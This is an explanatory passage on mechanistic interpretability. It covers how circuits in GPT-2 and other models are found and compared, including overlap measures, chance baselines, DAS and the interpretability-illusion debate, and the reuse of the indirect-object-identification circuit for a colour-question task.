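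Backups also make it difficult to know when a circuit is complete, because a circuit can match the intact model closely and still behave very differently once the same heads are removed from both. The IOI circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These were similar when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

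The published IOI circuit omits MLP blocks that its attention heads depend on. Wang and colleagues, and later Merullo and colleagues, searched only for attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute. In GPT-2 small, disabling any single MLP block after the first did little harm to IOI, but disabling all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

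Methods that score both attention heads and MLP blocks often select many MLP blocks. Li and Subramani report that MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that EAP-IG found. The overlap between two lists of heads could therefore differ greatly from the overlap between the full circuits.

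### Which methods recover circuits best

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and prompts. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. For each method, they built circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They ran each circuit with the remaining connections set to their values on the corrupted prompt and computed its faithfulness:

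faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component corrupted. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. One of the benchmark's two summary scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 across all sizes, so 0 is a perfect result. The scores for IOI were:

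| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

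EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and both summary scores. The version that blends internal activations was competitive but slower, since its running time grows with the number of layers. Of the four tasks, only IOI resembles the sentence completions in this field. The benchmark has no tasks on pronouns, filler-gap sentences or agreement, so the ranking may not hold for those.

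Exact patching did worse than its approximation in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they gave it too few examples, since it runs slowly. They also point out that exact patching, like EAP and EAP-IG, tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Circuits built from whole components did poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of an included head's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size, whether or not the task needs them.

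Using corrupted prompts to find circuits gave better results than using average activations, but the benchmark also tests circuits with corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use them.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues checked this with a model they had trained to perform IOI through a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranked a connection inside that circuit above one outside it; guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.81 when it blended activations and 0.71 when it blended inputs, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73. Exact patching scored 0.28. Even the methods that produce the most faithful circuits can therefore rank many connections wrongly, and these errors carry over into any comparison of two tasks' circuits.

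## Measuring how much two circuits share

Given a circuit for each of two tasks, researchers can count the components the circuits share. They can also intervene on the model to see whether one task depends on the other task's circuit. Finding out whether the tasks share a direction in the residual stream requires a separate test.

### Counting common components

Let A and B be the sets of components in two circuits, and let |A| be the number of components in A. The simplest measure is the share of one circuit that also belongs to the other:

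share of A = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A ∩ B is the set of components in both circuits. If A has 10 components, B has 40, and B contains all of A, the shared fraction of A is 1 but the shared fraction of B is only 0.25. A very large circuit will contain much of any other circuit, so these fractions are hard to interpret without the sizes of both circuits.

The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, gives one number for the pair:

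J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A ∪ B is the set of components in at least one of the circuits. In the example, J is 10/40 = 0.25, the highest possible value for circuits of these sizes. A low index may therefore reflect a difference in size rather than in content. Both measures also treat all components as equally important and ignore what each one does.

Researchers can count connections instead of components, which is usually stricter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for components, but the index for connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15. A component belongs to a circuit if any of its connections does, so a few hundred of the model's 32,491 connections can involve a large part of its 156 heads and MLP blocks.

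The index also depends on how researchers found the circuits. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and relevance patching, a method that replaces the gradient with another backward signal. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. An index is therefore hard to interpret if the two circuits come from different methods.

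### The overlap expected by chance

Two random sets also have some components in common. If a model has N components and the circuits have a and b of them, the expected number in common is ab/N. This gives a chance baseline of approximately:

J by chance ≈ (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model, the formula simplifies to p / (2 − p). This gives a baseline of 0.01 for circuits that contain 2% of the model, 0.05 for 10% and 0.25 for 40%. A looser threshold for including components therefore raises the index even when the tasks have nothing in common.

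The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of an overlap of exactly k components:

P(k) = C(b, k) · C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding up P for k and all larger overlaps gives the probability of an overlap of at least k. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses this probability as its significance test.

This baseline assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is often far from true. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 22 MLP blocks and one head, the simple formula gives a baseline of 0.05, but two random sets with that composition would share about 19 MLP blocks and have an index of about 0.68. Even an index above 0.6 would then be no evidence that the tasks are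 related, so a fair baseline has to use random sets with the same mix of MLP blocks and heads as the circuits.

### The 25 of 32 heads

The best-known overlap figure comes from Merullo and colleagues, who compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task that asks for the colour of an object listed in the prompt. They report that the two circuits in GPT-2 Medium share 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%. They don't call this a Jaccard index, but it is one, because 32 is the number of heads in the union of the circuits. The IOI circuit has 29 heads, four of which only it uses, and the Colored Objects circuit has 28, three of which only it uses.

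GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have 29 × 28 / 384 = 2.1 heads in common on average, and an index of about 0.04. The probability of 25 or more common heads is below one in 10³⁰. Even if both sets came from the same pool of only 100 heads, the expected index would be just 0.17. So the overlap is far above chance, although its exact size depends on several choices:

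| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, as published | 25/32 | 0.78 |
| Share of the IOI circuit | 25/29 | 0.86 |
| Share of the colour circuit | 25/28 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard index with one more head in the colour circuit only | 25/33 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard index with three IOI heads also in the colour circuit | 28/32 | 0.88 |

The last two rows concern the threshold. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which they describe as the smallest threshold that includes the relevant heads for both tasks. They mention that another head, 13.3, does the same job as the three heads found only in the colour circuit, but to a lesser extent. Counting it would lower the index to 0.76. Three of the four heads found only in the IOI circuit are also active in the colour task, where they slightly hurt the model's performance. Counting these three in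 both circuits would raise the index to 0.88.

The choice of denominator matters even more when Merullo and colleagues compare IOI with a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They report an overlap of 3 of 18 components, or 17%, but 18 is the size of the year circuit alone. The Jaccard index, which is comparable with the 0.78 figure, would be 3 / (18 + 29 − 3) = 0.07. Nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks, which the search for the IOI circuit could not select. Among heads alone, IOI shares 3 of the year circuit's 9, or 33%. All these figures are well below those for the colour task, but they differ by a factor of almost five. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact solution for quantifying overlap.

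### Running a task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether task B's circuit is sufficient for task A. Researchers calculate the usual faithfulness score on A's prompts, but leave B's circuit intact instead of A's.

For example, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.80 on IOI and 0.03 when a third name replaces the second "John". If the model still reached 1.9 with only a pronoun circuit intact, that circuit's faithfulness on IOI would be (1.9 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.50. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* then divides this by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, which therefore always scores 1.

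They found that pairs of circuits with similar overlap in components can differ in how faithful each circuit is on the other's task. The circuits for completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania" and "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems" have a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit has only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of the later-year task, one about prices and one about number sequences, have a similar index of 0.64, but each is highly faithful on the other's task.

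One reason for the disagreement is that the Jaccard index is the same in both directions and faithfulness is not. The category circuit, which is much larger than the others, is also moderately faithful on verb agreement and choosing pronouns for professions. A large circuit can support many tasks simply because it leaves more of the model intact.

Another reason is that some connections matter far more than others. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is often essential. For verb agreement, at about 250 connections, plain EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did. But it performed much worse than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked this connection. In IOI, an EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0 even though it contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

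Two circuits can also use the same components but connect them differently. The category and capital circuits share many components but relatively few connections. However, shared connections predicted cross-task faithfulness no better than shared components did (a correlation of 0.83, versus 0.86 for components). Both correlations are high partly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed. Overlap is a poor predictor for the pairs in between, which researchers most want to understand.

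The researchers also tried measuring what share of each circuit appears in the other, since the two shares can differ. This measure reflected the category circuit's wide coverage but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including the year and category tasks. They suggest weighting each connection by its importance, which would require researchers to publish importance scores with their circuits.

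A low cross-task faithfulness score may come from one missing connection in an otherwise shared circuit, and a high score may only reflect the circuit's size. Readers can also overrate a moderate score. On the capital task, the logit difference is 6.12 for normal prompts and −6.72 for corrupted ones, so a faithfulness of 0.61 leaves a logit difference of roughly 1.1 at best, a weak preference for the right country.

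### Damaging a circuit and testing another task

Cross-task ablation tests whether B's circuit is necessary for A. Li and Subramani set the outputs of every component in B's circuit to zero and measure how much accuracy on A falls:

drop of A from B = accuracy on A with the full model − accuracy on A without B's circuit

They compare this with the drop from removing A's own circuit. The difference is the specificity gap:

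specificity gap of A = drop of A from A − average drop of A from the other tasks' circuits

Suppose a model scores 90% on pronouns. Removing the pronoun circuit reduces this to 30%, removing the IOI circuit reduces it to 40%, and removing the addition circuit reduces it to 80%. The drops are 60, 50 and 10 points. The last two average 30 points, so the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points. This average obscures the most interesting result, that the IOI circuit matters to pronouns almost as much as the pronoun circuit does. Researchers who compare related tasks should therefore report each pair separately.

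Removing any large group of components can damage a model. Li and Subramani control for this by removing a random group with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. They also divide each pair of circuits, A and B, into the components in both, those only in A, and those only in B, and remove each group separately to test whether the shared components cause the damage.

A small gap, such as the one Li and Subramani measured for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, can have several causes. The tasks may use the same mechanism, or both circuits may contain components that every task needs. Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, so if every ablation brings it close to zero, the gap will be small whatever the circuits do.

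### Transferring a learned direction

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes DAS as a way to find information spread over many neurons. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output, while one-dimensional DAS learns a direction and replaces only the part of a vector that lies along it.

The method needs a base prompt, whose answer researchers want to change, and a source prompt, which calls for the new answer. Let h_base and h_source be the model's vectors for the two prompts at the same layer and position, and let d be a direction of length 1. The patched vector is:

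h_patched = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) d

The dot product d · h measures how far the vector h lies along d. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with h_base = (1, 4), h_source = (5, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The base lies 3.8 along d and the source 4.6, so the patch adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_base, which gives (1.48, 4.64). The new vector lies 4.6 along d, like the source, and keeps the base's component perpendicular to d.

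Researchers begin with a random direction and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjust it by gradient descent over many prompt pairs until the patched model tends to give the source's answer. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of new pairs for which the patched model gives the intended answer.

Wu and colleagues used DAS to find where GPT-2 small represents whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt was mentioned first or second. At the last word, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70% accuracy. When they trained a direction on the output of any one head in that layer, the accuracy was 0%, and the information appeared only when they combined several heads. DAS can therefore find a direction that many heads contribute to.

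To test whether two constructions share a representation, researchers train a direction on one and apply it unchanged to the other. They should also train a direction on the second construction to see how well the method can work there. If the transferred direction gives the intended answer in 60% of pairs and the construction's own direction does so in 80%, the transfer preserves three quarters of the achievable accuracy. Successful transfer is evidence of a shared representation because changing the vector along the same direction has the intended effect in both constructions.

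### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that changing activations along a direction can change a model's answer as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for the task. They call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the learned direction combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but which no later component reads, with a dormant direction, which later components read but which doesn't differ between the prompts.

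For example, suppose a vector has two entries and the answer depends only on the second. The base vector is (0, 0) and the source vector is (4, 0). Copying the whole source vector has no effect on the answer, because the second entry is 0 in both. Suppose we instead patch only along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along d is 4/√2 and the base's is 0, so the patched vector is (2, 2). The second entry has changed from 0 to 2, which changes the answer. A difference in the disconnected first entry has activated the dormant second entry.

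Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen inside MLP blocks, which have so many internal neurons that many directions don't affect the block's output. In IOI, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP block that appeared to encode the names' positions, although Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributed very little. They don't reject DAS, and they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

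Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is a small network that copies a number x into its first and third hidden units and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the correct explanation, since it carries x to the output. But their test removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore, which removes 80% of the third unit's effect.

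Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP block produced the intended name in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that this training may only find a direction that returns one answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

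These objections weaken the original examples, but a trained direction can still have effects that the model's own vectors do not. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each direction with a patch of the whole vector at the same place, which involves no training. For small changes, the effect of patching along d is approximately:

effect of d ≈ (d · w) × (d · Δ)

Δ is the difference between the source and base vectors, and w is the gradient, which gives the answer's sensitivity to each entry. In the example above, Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the diagonal has an effect of 2 and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −2. These add up to 0, the effect of copying the whole vector. In general, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the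 opposite sign.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the usual DAS training favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the last vector before the output changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the whole vector. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, the usual training also produced effects at places where copying the whole vector had no significant effect.

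Good transfer between constructions does not show that the model uses a learned direction to solve either task. Suppose the answer in both constructions is either a full stop or a pronoun. A learned direction could combine a difference that the model ignores in both constructions with a dormant pattern that favours pronouns. This direction would transfer well. Patching the whole vector in both constructions would reveal the problem, because the answer would barely change.

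## The indirect object circuit and its reuse for questions about colour

The overlap of 25 heads out of 32 comes from comparing the circuit for IOI with the circuit for questions about the colours of objects. Its meaning depends on what those heads do, which researchers know in unusual detail for IOI. Both results are early and come from small models. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022 for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), and Merullo and colleagues published the comparison in 2023 for the somewhat larger GPT-2 Medium.

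### How the circuit completes one sentence

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit works mainly at "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

At "went", previous-token heads attend to the word before it and copy information about that word. The vector for "went" then encodes that the previous word is "John".

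At the second "John", two kinds of heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", which they find using information the previous-token heads wrote there. Induction heads normally help a model continue repeated text by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, their output instead marks "John" as a repeat and indicates where the first mention is.

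At "to", the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy information from it. This information enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to the first "John". They then attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues sort the 26 heads into seven classes:

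| Class | Heads | Attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | signals the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to "went" | signals the repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
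| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" to various names | replace the name movers if these are disabled |

Some of these roles also hold outside IOI sentences. To test the name movers, the researchers took the vector at the position of each of many names and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the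 current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy.

The evidence is weaker for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which spread their attention over several words. These heads affect the answer through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes and suggest that they amplify the signal from the other duplicate-token and induction heads.

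The researchers also built a 13-head circuit that can do the task, half the size of the 26-head one. It leaves out the negative and backup name movers and keeps only two of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 below the model's. But when the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the model, the smaller circuit diverged from the model much more than the larger one did. The size of the IOI circuit, and therefore its overlap with any other circuit, depends on whether researchers include heads that matter mainly when others are missing.

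### Avoiding a name or avoiding a position

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from the name "John" wherever it occurs, or from the place where "John" first occurred, whatever word is there. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced only the outputs of these four heads with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. The resulting logit differences were:

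| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Position of first mention unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated to either name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Reversing the position is enough to make "John" the model's more likely answer, but changing the name is not.

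The position signal probably represents the distance between the two mentions. When the researchers took the outputs from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). The signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with outputs from prompts with a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect, so information about the name must reach the S-inhibition heads another way, perhaps directly from the second "John".

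The mechanism depends on exactly one of the two names being repeated. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause about the gift, both names occurred twice, and GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened in only 0.4% of prompts.

A signal that points to a position could be useful in many tasks, because it does not depend on the word at that position being a name. This is one reason to expect other tasks to reuse the same heads.

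But even within IOI, the same heads can carry different information. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, examined GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They compared prompts beginning "When John and Mary" and "When Mary and John". In both, John gives the bag and "Mary" is the right answer.

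The important heads were largely the same whichever name came first, but they used completely different features. When "Mary" came second, the model represented it as the name after "and", and the final word retrieved a name in that position. When "Mary" came first, the repeated "John" suppressed this route, and the model relied on a feature for the person or object likely to be the main topic. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation "non-rigorous" and say that it might not generalise beyond the prompts they analysed.

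### Heads that oppose or replace the name movers

The two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Removing one from the circuit left a logit difference of 3.13 or 3.27, depending on the head, while removing both raised it to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it answers wrongly during training.

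The eight backup name movers do not all behave alike before any heads are disabled. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 prefers the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John". When the researchers disabled the name movers, head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, also helped the right answer slightly. Two circuits could therefore share all their backup heads but use them differently when no heads are disabled.

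### A question about the colour of a pencil

Merullo and colleagues adapted the Colored Objects task from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt begins with an example question about the colour of one object, followed by the answer. It then lists three new objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. The researchers made 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours. For path patching, they used variants of each prompt in which the final question is about a different object from the same list.

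Both the colour task and IOI require the model to match a word with an earlier mention and use the match to choose among several candidates in the prompt. The match identifies the name to avoid in IOI and the object whose colour the model should give in the colour task. Grammatically, the tasks have little in common, since the colour task has no giver or recipient and its answer is a colour.

The researchers had been studying the colour task for other work and noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so the task was not a random choice. The overlap they found therefore shows how much two tasks can share when they appear to need the same method, but it can't be used to estimate how much two arbitrary tasks would share.

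GPT-2 small performs poorly on the colour task, so the experiments used GPT-2 Medium. This model gave the right colour in only 49.6% of prompts, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three colours in the list. Its answer was always one of those three, so it can evidently identify the candidates even when it chooses the wrong one.

### The IOI circuit in a larger model

Before comparing the tasks, Merullo and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their IOI prompts, and path patching found the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small. The most important mover heads include 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The inhibition heads are 12.3, 13.4 and a third head, listed as 13.13 in the main text and 13.14 in part of the appendix. Head numbers in GPT-2 Medium do not correspond to those in GPT-2 small.

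This replication was uncertain beforehand. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at GPT-2 Medium and found that some heads with a direct effect on the output attended to neither name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

The models differ most clearly in their negative mover heads. In GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the giver, which is the wrong name, and lowers that name's score. This helps the model, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to the right name and lower its score. Head 19.1 is also the most important single head for the logit difference in IOI. Path patching to its queries showed that heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 direct its attention, and that these are mostly separate from the heads that direct the other movers.

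### Shared steps and different choices

Path patching on the colour task led to a sequence of steps much like that of IOI:

| Step | IOI | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | the second "John" matches the first | "pencil" in the question matches "pencil" in the list |
| Use it to choose | inhibition heads direct attention away from "John" | content-gatherer heads direct attention towards the pencil's colour |
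| Copy the answer | movers copy the other name | movers copy the selected colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | the negative mover lowers "John" | the negative mover has almost no effect |

The heads that detect repeats and those that copy the answer are largely the same in both tasks. For example, duplicate-token head 6.4 and induction head 9.3 attend from the second "pencil" to the first "pencil" or to the word after it. The mover heads, which copy the answer, differ mainly in how much they matter to each task. In the colour task, 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 for 13%, while 18.5 matters much more in IOI than in the colour task.

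The content gatherers are heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15. From the last token of the prompt, they attend mostly to the object in the question and to the word "color", and they influence the movers' queries. To check this role, Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9%, averaged over three such selections.

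Blocking only the content gatherers' attention to the object had much the same effect as blocking their attention to the whole question. Blocking their attention to "color" had no harmful effect, possibly because the solved example and other parts of the prompt also indicate that the answer should be a colour.

The colour circuit has three content gatherers in place of IOI's three inhibition heads and one negative mover. In the colour task, the inhibition heads still attend to all three colours in the list and to the answer in the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. They slightly hurt performance, since patching in their outputs from an altered prompt improved the logit difference by about 1 to 3%. The negative mover places most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% on the colours.

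The overlap is therefore highest for finding an earlier mention of a word and copying a word from the prompt, which are useful in many kinds of text, and lowest for selecting which candidate to copy. The 78% figure gives all these heads equal weight, although the few that differ largely determine which answer the model gives in each task.

### Redirecting four heads

In IOI, the inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the wrong name. If this connection also works in other tasks, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. Merullo and colleagues tested this by overriding the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head at the last token. In the pencil example, they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". They left the model's weights and all other heads unchanged.

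| Heads redirected | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting all four heads corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers and introduced no new mistakes. The separate gains of 28.5 and 31.9 points add up to more than the combined gain of 44.1 points, so for many prompts either change alone was enough to correct the answer.

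The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The intervention requires the researchers to know which two colours are wrong, so it gives the model information about the answer. The result for the negative mover is also not very surprising, because this head lowers the score of any word it attends to. Making it attend to the wrong colours directly lowers their scores.

The inhibition heads provide a better test because they work mainly through other heads. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. All of these changes are what we would expect from the IOI circuit. The researchers measured them only on the 496 prompts that the model had originally answered correctly, so the changes are not simply the result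 of wrong answers becoming right.

The negative mover cannot have caused these changes in the main movers, because it is in layer 19 and none of them is in a later layer. One inhibition head, 12.3, also directly lowers the scores of words it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement. Among all the heads they had not redirected, those with the largest original effect on the output tended to increase their contribution most (rank correlation 0.69), as one would expect if the inhibition heads act through the movers.

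A random-head control would strengthen the result. The researchers ran one for the content gatherers but report none for the redirection, so it remains possible that pointing other heads in layers 12 and 13 at the wrong colours would also help.

GPT-2 Medium may fail to use the inhibition heads properly because of the order of its layers. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns is incomplete when the inhibition heads need it. A deeper model might have similar heads in later layers, which could partly explain why larger models do better on such tasks, though they did not test this.

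Some errors have causes other than missing inhibition. Mover 19.15 attends too strongly to "brown" and sometimes copies it even from the solved example. The model is also sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the colours.

The experiment suggests a kind of sharing that an overlap count misses. The inhibition heads count as a difference between the two circuits because they don't help the unaltered model name colours. But when they receive the right input, their connection to the movers appears to work in both tasks. This is evidence that the heads can do the same job in both tasks, but not that GPT-2 Medium normally uses them that way.

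### Years and capital cities

Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuits for two tasks that they expected to have less in common with IOI. One is Greater-Than, the later-year task. Four of the 18 components in its circuit (22%) also belong to the colour circuit. Three of these are induction heads (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9) that are also in the IOI circuit. The fourth, mover head 14.14, attends to the last two digits of the starting year. MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison.

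The reported overlap with IOI is only three components because it leaves out 14.14, which the paper elsewhere lists among the most important IOI movers. Including 14.14 would make the overlap with IOI the same as with the colour task.

In the other task, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". The researchers path-patched 200 pairs of prompts with different countries, using only one-token countries and capitals, and found a circuit of nine MLP blocks and seven attention heads. The MLP blocks add information to the vector for the country, and the heads then attend to the country and raise the score of its capital.

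Four of those seven heads (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are movers in both the IOI and the colour circuits. The overlap is 25% of the capital circuit but 57% of its heads. Two other movers from those circuits, 15.14 and 17.4, also contribute, though less. The capital task has no repeated name or list of candidates, and the answer does not appear in the prompt. Movers can therefore extract related information from a word as well as copy the word.

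If a task about geography uses many of the same movers, finding them in both the IOI and colour circuits is only weak evidence that those two tasks are linguistically related. Overlap in the heads that detect repeats is stronger evidence, but the Greater-Than result shows that some of these heads are widely used too. The redirection experiment provides more specific evidence because it concerns how a model uses a repeated word to choose between candidates.

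### Less overlap in larger GPT-2 models

Merullo and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. For each task, they used path patching to find the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the output. They didn't trace the circuits further back, so the results concern only the final step of each circuit.

In GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, five of the top ten heads were the same for both tasks: 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17. All five are movers. Two random sets of ten heads would share 0.14 heads on average, so this overlap is still far above chance. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the two top-ten lists shared no heads.

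The researchers then examined what the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did on the colour prompts. Half of them played the same role in both tasks. Heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 acted as movers, and 39.9 acted as a negative mover. Yet none of these five was among the ten most important heads on the colour prompts. The researchers suggest that larger models have more possible paths to an answer, so two tasks are less likely to depend most on the same heads.

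Another difference is that nine of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL are in layers 35 to 42, while eight of the ten colour heads are in layers 21 to 33. The model may therefore select a colour earlier than a name. It is hard to tell from only the top ten heads for each task whether the late mover heads repeat a choice that earlier heads have made.

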